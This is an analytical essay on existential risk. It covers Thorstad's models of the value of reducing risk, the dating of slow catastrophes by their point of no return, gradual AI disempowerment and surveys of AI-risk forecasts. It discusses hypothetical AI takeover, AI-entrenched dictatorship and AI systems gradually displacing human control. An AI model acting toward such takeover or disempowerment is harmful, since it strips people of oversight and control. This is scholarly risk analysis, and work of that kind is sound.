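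*What is existential security* adds that the risk needn't keep falling if it is low enough to begin with. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk until then is a steady one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk is about 1%. A constant risk makes catastrophe certain only if time is unlimited.

Ord gives two reasons why risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Some work, such as founding institutions that manage dangerous technologies, makes many later centuries safer. The number of dangerous technologies that can be invented may also be limited.

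The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will later become very low. Its name comes from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that humanity had become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough not to. Ord calls the same period the Precipice and told Wiblin and colleagues that it could last only a handful of centuries, because people will either bring the risk down or eventually suffer a catastrophe. The arithmetic is sound if the risk is one in six per century, but it doesn't show which of the two will happen.

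### What is one safer century worth?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, contrary to intuition, reducing existential risk is often no more valuable when the risk is higher. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century humanity completes has the same value, v, that the risk per century is always r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

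Humanity completes the first century with probability 1 − r, the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore v × S, where:

S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...

Multiplying S by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)S = S − (1 − r). Rearranging gives S = (1 − r)/r, and the future is worth:

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999.

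Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were:

- This century's risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving it rises by fr.
- Surviving it secures this century's value, v, and the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
- The gain is fr × v/r, which is fv.

The r cancels out, so halving this century's risk adds 0.5v whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth 5v. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth 50v. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only v, the value of one extra century.

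Ord accepts this result. He told Wiblin and colleagues that on the simple model, work on existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. He also used the result against people who dismiss the subject because they think the risk is low, arguing that if they are right, humanity probably has a very long future to protect.

Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth *less* when the risk is high. It is worth 0.05v at a risk of 20% and 0.5v at a risk of 2%. In the simple model, a high risk this century comes with a high risk in every later one, which lowers the expected value of the future. In the earlier asteroid example, one percentage point was worth the same whatever the starting probability, because the good future had a fixed value of 100.

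*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, tests whether more generous assumptions change the result. If each century is worth more than the last, with the tenth worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5v when it is 20%. If somebody could instead cut the risk by a tenth in every century at once, the gain at 20% would be about 0.56v. These gains are useful, but far smaller than the astronomical benefits that people often claim for this work.

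### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom made one such claim in 2013. He imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because a one in 100 million chance of saving 10^16 lives saves 10^8 on average.

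Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls the claim misleading, because it works only for the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. To save all 10^16 lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about 1.8 in a million to give humanity even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long. (Thorstad's paper gives 1.6.) That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many people who worry about existential risk assign to this century. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, sustained for the whole billion years.

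A reader might easily think that Bostrom means cutting *this* century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million. On the simple model, with a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5v, or five billion lives in Bostrom's scenario, so that cut is worth 50 lives. Saving 50 lives is well worth doing, but Bostrom's figure is two million times larger.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on pandemics. They assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years. In their most favourable case, a year of life cost about 13 cents. Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, since people saved from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war, and the cost rose to $50. When he also assumed that the spending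 lowers the risk only in the present century, it rose to $250. His rough benchmark for the best global health charities is $100, so with both changes the pandemic spending is less cost-effective than those charities.

Both criticisms depend on a high risk continuing forever. If the risk is instead one in six this century and halves every century, humanity would have about an 84% chance of surviving all later centuries if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about 84 million lives in Bostrom's scenario, which is close to what he said. So his sentence could exaggerate by about 19% or by a factor of two million, depending on what happens to the risk after this century, which he doesn't specify there.

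### The reply from the time of perils

Thorstad regards the time of perils as the best reply to his own argument. In *High risk, low reward*, the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The second part is the added chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table shows Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%. On the simple model, the same action is worth 0.1v.

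| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The time of perils can therefore make work on existential risk enormously valuable, but only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, since a long life may follow, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

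Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People who think the risk is high now usually attribute it to powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful. So their reason for pessimism about this century seems to apply to the next one too.

He also thinks the appeal to growing wisdom lacks detail. For example, countries might learn to act together. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, its decision-makers would be responsible for twenty times as many people, so they would have at most twenty times as much reason to care about extinction. (The increase would be smaller for China and India, which each have more than 15%.) That would help, but the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold to go from 20% to 0.1%.

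Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to let others pay.

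Moving to other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth.

These objections show that the hypothesis is unproven, not that it is false. Thorstad also sets aside what may be the best argument for it, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission because AI accounts for so much of Ord's total. Ord gets his one-in-ten estimate for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. That risk can recur every century if each new generation of AI brings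 another chance of losing control, but not if humanity goes through the transition only once.

### Risk figures need a period

A risk figure has no clear meaning without a time period. A one-in-six risk is alarming if it applies to each century, but it would be very good news if it were the total risk over all time.

Even a small error in the time period matters. *High risk, low reward* gives Ord's one in six as the risk by 2100, but his estimate covers the hundred years from 2020. If the risk is spread evenly over those years, the risk by 2100 should be about 14%.

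A bigger problem with requiring a catastrophe to be likely soon is that the definition can exclude dangers that will probably end humanity eventually. A rule that requires at least a 1% chance within the next hundred years would exclude a constant risk of 0.1% per century, which has a 63% chance of ending humanity within a thousand centuries. If the risk per century is a constant r above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, and the first century accounts for a share r of that probability. At 1% per century, a definition that counts only the next hundred years leaves out 99% of the cumulative risk.

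The share of the risk that such a definition leaves out therefore depends on the time of perils. If the risk starts at one in six and halves every century, a definition limited to the first hundred years covers 56% of the total.

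## When does a slow catastrophe happen?

A definition that counts only catastrophes in the next hundred years needs a rule for dating them. The date is obvious when an asteroid kills everyone within days, but a slow catastrophe has two possible dates, which can be centuries apart. One is when people die or their lives become much worse. The other is the point of no return, after which nobody can realistically prevent that harm.

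If people need forty years to build a spacecraft and deflect the asteroid due in 500 years, the harm comes in year 500 but the point of no return comes in year 460. If they needed 490 years, the point of no return would be only ten years away, although the harm would be just as distant.

Many of the catastrophes that people call "certain but distant" are easier to classify once both dates are clear. If a disaster in 300 years is certain only as long as nobody acts, its point of no return is still ahead and may be close. If people could once have prevented the disaster but no longer can, the point of no return has passed. Dated that way, the catastrophe isn't distant at all. It has already happened, and only the harm is still to come. (The heat death of the universe has no point of no return, because nobody ever had a chance to prevent it.)

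### The takeover and the volcano

Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth. It uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and nobody can escape. The regime rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades and everyone dies.

They place the existential catastrophe at the takeover. The eruption was bad, but after the takeover it was "only a matter of time until something or other finished things off". A definition limited to extinction, such as the one in the American Act, places the catastrophe at the eruption. If the regime took over next year, a thirty-year estimate of existential risk would have to include the takeover, but a thirty-year estimate of extinction risk could leave it out.

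The earlier date depends on the unstated assumption that free people would have had a better future. They might have stored enough food to survive the eruption, or settled other planets before it came. If the eruption would have killed them anyway, the regime deprived humanity of thousands of years of freedom but of nothing after that, and the eruption would be a better candidate for the existential catastrophe.

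Greaves allows an existential catastrophe to be dated before most of its harm, though this may also seem odd. The early date would be ruled out if an event were a catastrophe only because of the losses that are part of it. That rule works fairly well for the Boxing Day tsunami, since the deaths are part of what people mean by the tsunami. She rejects it for existential catastrophes because most of the value they destroy lies in the long future afterwards. Even in a sudden extinction, the deaths on the day are only a small part of the loss as she measures it.

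Ord dates climate change by its point of no return too. In *The Precipice*, his main concern is not that warming will end humanity this century but that people may now "all but lock in such a disaster for the future" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). Under this rule, his estimate for the hundred years to 2120 would exclude a decline that began in 2050 but remained reversible until 2150, however much people suffered in the meantime.

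In 2002, Bostrom accepted that a whimper, in which humanity gradually loses what it values, might take a long time. But he thought it could still matter for policy, because decisions made soon might make that outcome inevitable.

### How certain must permanence be?

There is usually some chance of return. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it.

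Let a free future be worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 1, and immediate extinction 0. If the takeover surprises everyone, expected value is about 100 beforehand. Afterwards it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.99. Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what has to be lost:

| What must be lost | Verdict at the takeover | If the dictatorship lasts | If it soon falls |
|---|---|---|---|
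| Potential, meaning the best future still possible | Not a catastrophe, since a future worth 100 is still possible | Not a catastrophe while any chance of overthrow remains | Not a catastrophe |
| Value actually lost | 99% likely to be a catastrophe | A catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Expected value | A catastrophe | A catastrophe | A catastrophe, followed by a eucatastrophe |

Greaves rejects this reading of "potential" because of the first verdict. The second is reasonable, but nobody living under the dictatorship could be sure of it. Only the third can be reached at once and will stand whatever happens later. If rebels succeed, expected value rises from 1.99 to 100, a huge gain of the kind Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a eucatastrophe. Greaves likes this description because, given what people knew, the takeover was worth giving up almost anything to avoid, yet it turned out far less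 badly than they expected.

With a cut-off of 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if the chance of overthrowing the dictatorship is below about 49%, whereas with a cut-off of 90%, that chance must be below about 9%. Ord's definition allows for a "remote chance of recovery", which describes 1% well and 9% passably, but not 49%. The 90% cut-off therefore fits the ordinary meaning of "permanent" much better.

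Greaves's preferred definition keeps the word "permanent" as well as the expected value. She describes the cases that worry people as ones where *expected* welfare is lower across the whole future. On that reading, the test is the forecast at the time of the takeover, so the word "permanent" does not bring the original problem back. If rebels happen to overthrow the dictatorship after fifty years, the actual loss wasn't permanent, but their success does not change that forecast.

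### Discovering a catastrophe

In another of Greaves's examples, "secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and expect to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else finds out some time later.

If the point of no return is when people lose hope, it comes at the discovery. Before the discovery, they might reasonably have given the resistance a 60% chance of success, so on the earlier figures the expected value was 60.4, and afterwards it is 1. Updating the probabilities would alone make the discovery an existential catastrophe, like the observatory's report on the asteroid. Greaves would rather place the catastrophe at the takeover. It would be just as real if the inner circle kept its secret forever and people went on hoping.

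Her solution is again imaging, which counts only what a discovery would cause, not what it would reveal. Learning that the dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the chance of winning stays at 60%, the expected value stays at 60.4, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

Imaging gives the right answer about the discovery, but whether it places the catastrophe at the takeover depends on how one describes the takeover. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over" and people would reasonably expect a 60% chance of defeating it, expected value falls from 100 to 60.4, which is too small a fall to meet either cut-off. If the event is "a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow takes over", expected value falls from 100 to 1. Greaves's verdict follows only from the second description, which nobody outside the inner circle could have known to be true. This is less of a problem for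 the alternative that uses real chances instead of evidence, because the AI technology lowers the chance of escape whether or not anyone knows about it.

Greaves admits that this has little practical importance. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would not justify banning research into the dictatorship's weaknesses, because a ban would prevent good news as well as bad. But the distinction is useful for deciding when a catastrophe happened. Public alarm can come long after the point of no return, or long before it, in which case the alarm may save people.

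### Gradual harm from AI

A speaker on a 2024 RAND panel suggested that AI may be a slow-moving catastrophe. The more familiar fear is that a superintelligent AI suddenly takes over. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the familiar view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis.

The decisive hypothesis is that one extremely capable AI with access to most of the world's infrastructure causes an abrupt disaster. The accumulative hypothesis is that many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage to markets, governments and public trust. The damage adds up and spreads, society becomes less able to absorb shocks, and eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but together change the climate.

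Her main example is set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots spread, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

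The harm in this story is easy to date, but the point of no return is harder. If the cyberattack was a fluke and society might otherwise have regained its strength, the point of no return was the attack. If society had become so fragile that some shock was bound to destroy it, the point of no return came years earlier, and the attack played the same role as the supervolcano. Other cases fall in between. If a fatal shock is five times as likely as a successful repair in any given year, a society that becomes fragile has about an 83% chance of eventually collapsing, so most of its expected value is lost before the collapse happens.

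Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's remark that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event" and takes him to mean a sudden one. But a decisive event needn't be sudden or dramatic. In the same passage Ord calls it "the point where we failed", which fits a point of no return, and his treatment of climate change shows that he allows for slow disasters. So her two hypotheses differ more in how the damage spreads than in whether there is a decisive moment.

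The weakest step in her scenario is the last one. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she cites COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread to every country, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and COVID-19 is a poor example of a disaster without recovery.

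### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a better reason to expect the loss to be permanent. In their account, nothing needs to collapse. Economies and governments keep working but stop needing people, who therefore lose the means to change them. It happens roughly like this:

1. AI replaces human labour and judgement. It is cheap to copy and never gets tired, while a person takes years to train. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and countries feel the same pressure from their rivals. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to do, so human skills decline even before the jobs disappear.
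2. Money stops flowing to workers. Pay for labour has been about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI earns the income and makes more of the purchasing decisions, production will follow human wishes less closely.
3. Governments need their citizens less. They now rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that taxes AI profits and uses AI for policing has less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their populations.
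4. Culture changes as well. AI systems write, recommend and provide company, and may eventually spread ideas among themselves. A belief that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but that limit disappears if AI can keep the belief going.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from AI can pay to influence laws and public opinion. Even remedies can backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.
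6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence what happens. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

This could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and each one does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure even necessities. Relative disempowerment could easily escape notice. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People might therefore pass the point of no return while their incomes are still growing.

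The loss of control and the last deaths may still be fairly close together. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI, and dies out as a result, at 50%. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The forecast is one person's guess, but it shows how much the choice of date matters. An estimate of the risk before 2040 would include those 40 points if it dated the catastrophe by the loss of control, but not if it used the last deaths.

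### Can anyone identify the point of no return?

A definition that places a slow catastrophe at a particular moment is of little use if nobody can identify that moment. Convergence Analysis quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote of a similar scenario that "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among the questions that still need research. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to set the values of her critical thresholds, and accepts that nobody yet knows which early warnings to look for.

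She answers the objection that her hypothesis is too complicated to be useful by arguing that the world is complicated. A simple story about one rogue machine is easier to follow, but it misses how harms interact. She proposes that regulators monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. These measurements could show that people are losing influence, but not, by themselves, when the loss becomes irreversible.

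The point of no return may also be a period rather than a single date. The version of Greaves's definition that uses real chances depends on how far expected value falls between two dates. Suppose that people's chances of regaining control shrink gradually, so that humanity loses 5% of its remaining expected value each year from 2035. No single year's loss is large enough to be an existential catastrophe, but the total loss passes 50% in 2049 and 90% in 2080.

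The choice of cut-off can also determine whether a slow catastrophe happens before or after a deadline. With a cut-off of 50%, the decline becomes an existential catastrophe before 2050, but with a cut-off of 90%, the same decline becomes one only in the second half of the century.

People can plan without knowing the exact date of the point of no return. If someone thinks it is equally likely to fall in any year from 2030 to 2059, waiting until 2040 carries a one in three chance of being too late, which is a good reason to act early.

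### Is there time to put things right?

The most natural objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would see it coming and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would check it. They describe societies that slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", which he finds implausible given the history of technology.

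English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and screenwriters' demands for protection. He adds that many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise more easily than the textile workers did. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

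His criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries, and she discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the ability to correct mistakes is among the things people would lose. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions work partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot. Countries that held back might also keep their citizens' influence but lose power to countries that didn't.

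Whether slowness helps therefore depends on how long people keep the power to act. If they have a 20% chance of correcting course in each decade, they have about a 67% chance of doing so within five decades, and this cumulative chance keeps rising after that. If the chance per decade starts at 20% but halves every decade, the cumulative chance is only about 34% after five decades and never rises much above 35%, however long the decline lasts.

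The historical examples don't show which case is more realistic. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The mechanism he describes can also protect AI, since he expects people whose livelihoods depend on it to form a bloc that defends it. Still, his basic point is sound. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could gradually lose influence, but the competitive pressures they describe may be weaker than organised opposition, especially if the opposition starts early. Conflict might not make the world safer, though. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI might cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

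Some researchers put the remedy later in the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. Much of the response would then be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met. That would prevent starvation, but if it meant dependence on the state, it would not restore people's influence, so the problem in the fifth step above would remain.

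### Is every social problem existential?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that existential risk research relies on "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment" and has fallen behind the study of climate and natural disasters. A list that considers each threat alone can miss harms that compound one another. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, for example, unemployment, propaganda and a power cut would each look survivable on such a list, but the danger comes from all of them happening at once.

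But if harms can combine, almost any social problem might contribute to an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis warns that the term loses its meaning when people apply it to events that would leave much of humanity's potential intact. Kasirzadeh agrees that not all social risks are existential, but she does not set a threshold.

A problem can add to existential risk without being an existential catastrophe. If forged videos raised the probability of a permanent collapse from 10% to 10.1%, they would remove only about 0.1% of expected value, which is too little to be an existential catastrophe but still adds slightly to existential risk. Under Bostrom's standard, which has no minimum probability, a great many things add to existential risk in this way. Researchers can then ask how much each problem adds, alone and in combination, instead of arguing over whether it counts as an existential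 risk.

A harder case is relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but AI makes the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. Cremer and Kemp object that definitions based on lost value build one group's ideals into the study of existential risk. They give the example of a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would disagree.

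That criticism applies less to disempowerment, because a person doesn't need unusual ideals to object to losing all say in how the world is run. Someone who cares only about comfort and safety might not consider it a catastrophe, but would still have a reason to care who is in control, because people without influence could do nothing if their comfort later ended.

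## How do estimates of AI risk change with the time horizon?

Estimating the risk from AI requires choosing an outcome and a period, and both choices can change the estimate a great deal. The most detailed evidence comes from a study in which the same 22 people forecast several outcomes over several periods.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration" they ran for the Forecasting Research Institute, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven participants were "concerned" about AI, mainly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The other eleven were "sceptics", comprising two experts and nine superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, argued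 online and in video calls, and made forecasts.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. These figures show what participants believed shortly after GPT-4 came out, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

### A collapse lasting a million years

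Rosenberg and colleagues counted both human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. In an unrecoverable collapse, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years without a break. The collapse had to begin before 2100.

This gives "permanent" an exact meaning and dates a slow catastrophe from when it begins. One sceptic had overlooked that a disaster this century that made extinction almost inevitable would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. Noticing this was one reason the sceptic raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%. Another was a better sense of how worried some AI developers were. The sceptic later lowered the forecast to 0.2%, partly after working out that an economy that small would mean the death of at least 85% of the population, and partly after deciding that a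 military AI arms race might add less risk than it had seemed to. Some of these changes therefore came from reading the definition more closely.

The definition also leaves out futures in which most people survive but permanently lose control. The most worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone, at least not immediately. Ord's definition could count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe, so under it the participant would have had less reason to lower the estimate.

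As a check, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a milder outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%. They describe these forecasts as closer together than the ones for existential catastrophe, which is true of the ratio between the medians (32 rather than about 167) but not of the difference (31 percentage points rather than about 20). The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

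### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the group also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included:

- human extinction, whether people used AI to cause it, an AI caused it intentionally, or it happened by accident;
- a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level;
- a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, through misuse of AI or through AI itself. (The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

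| Outcome and period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe before 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any outcome in the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The same, at some time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because the median answer in each row may come from a different person.

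The ratio between the estimates falls from 167 in the top row to 1.3 in the bottom row, which looks like near-agreement, but both the outcome and the period differ between those rows. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from the change of outcome. Using the wider set of outcomes with the same 2100 deadline lowers the ratio to 4.6, and extending the period to a thousand years then lowers it to 1.3. In percentage points, only the longer period narrows the gap, since the wider set increases it from 20 points to 27 and the longer period then cuts it to 10. So it is hard to say how much of the agreement is due to time. A forecast of extinction alone over a thousand years would settle the matter, but the survey's questions about later periods covered only the whole set.

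The two groups also worried about different outcomes. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians added up to about 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction and 6.5% for low well-being. Extinction was the largest part of the concerned group's estimate, at 15.5%. A sceptic and a safety researcher can therefore both put the risk at "about a third" even though the sceptic fears a miserable surveillance state and the researcher fears that everyone will die.

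Many of the bad futures the sceptics predict might not be existential catastrophes, because populations and well-being can recover. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) accurately summarises the result by saying that some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next thousand years, but this is not the same as a 30% chance of extinction.

The time horizon still matters a lot. The concerned group placed about 90% of its risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed only about a fifth of theirs there. One sceptic said their view of existential risk from AI would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A definition that ignores everything after 2100 would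 therefore exclude most of the risk the sceptics expect, but little of the risk the concerned group expects.

### The persuasion tournament

The collaboration followed up on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its participants forecast the probability of both extinction and a "catastrophe", meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

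| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

For the same deadline, the experts' estimate for catastrophe is four times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' is almost six times theirs. The two groups differ from each other by even more, roughly eightfold for extinction.

Moving the deadline later should raise the estimated probability of extinction. Extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100, so nobody can consistently give the later date a lower probability. The size of the increase depends on when a forecaster expects the danger to come, so two people who agree about 2100 may disagree widely about 2030.

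### A hundred-year limit that hardly mattered

Surveys of AI researchers offer a test with far more people. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the results. In 2023, each of the respondents who reached this part of the survey saw one of three questions at random:

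| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first question, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Adding the hundred-year limit to the question left the median estimate at 5% and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. If the risk were 14.4% in every century, it would accumulate, and the estimate without a limit should be close to 100%. Two explanations fit these figures. The researchers may have thought that nearly all the danger lies in the next hundred years, perhaps because humanity has to get through the arrival of advanced AI only once, or they may have given much the same answer whatever the deadline.

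The middle row is some evidence for the less flattering one. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large and random. Describing the danger more vividly may have made it seem more likely.

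People's answers about dates are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely human-level AI was by certain years, and asked others in what year its likelihood would reach certain levels. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

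All respondents also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, assuming that somebody builds it. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. In 2022 the median was the same, but the mean was 14%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the probability at zero.

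Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions received similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good reply to the concern that one badly worded question produced the result. But all four questions mention extinction and ask for a number, so they can't show what researchers would have said unprompted. Similar answers also aren't evidence that the researchers know the true figure.

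AI Impacts has published a newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), with answers from December 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the respondents put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, a quarter put it at 25% or more, and the median was 10%.

The median seems to have doubled since 2023, but researchers' views may have changed much less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023, 47% of researchers already answered the first question with 10% or more. If a few in every hundred had moved from 5% to 10%, the median would have risen from 5% to 10% too.

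Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, an online guide to estimates of AI risk, converts several of them into a risk per year. It notes that the researchers' 10% cannot be converted because the survey sets no date. A 10% risk is about 1% a year if it is spread over ten years, but about 0.01% a year if it is spread over a thousand.

### Estimates made in 2026

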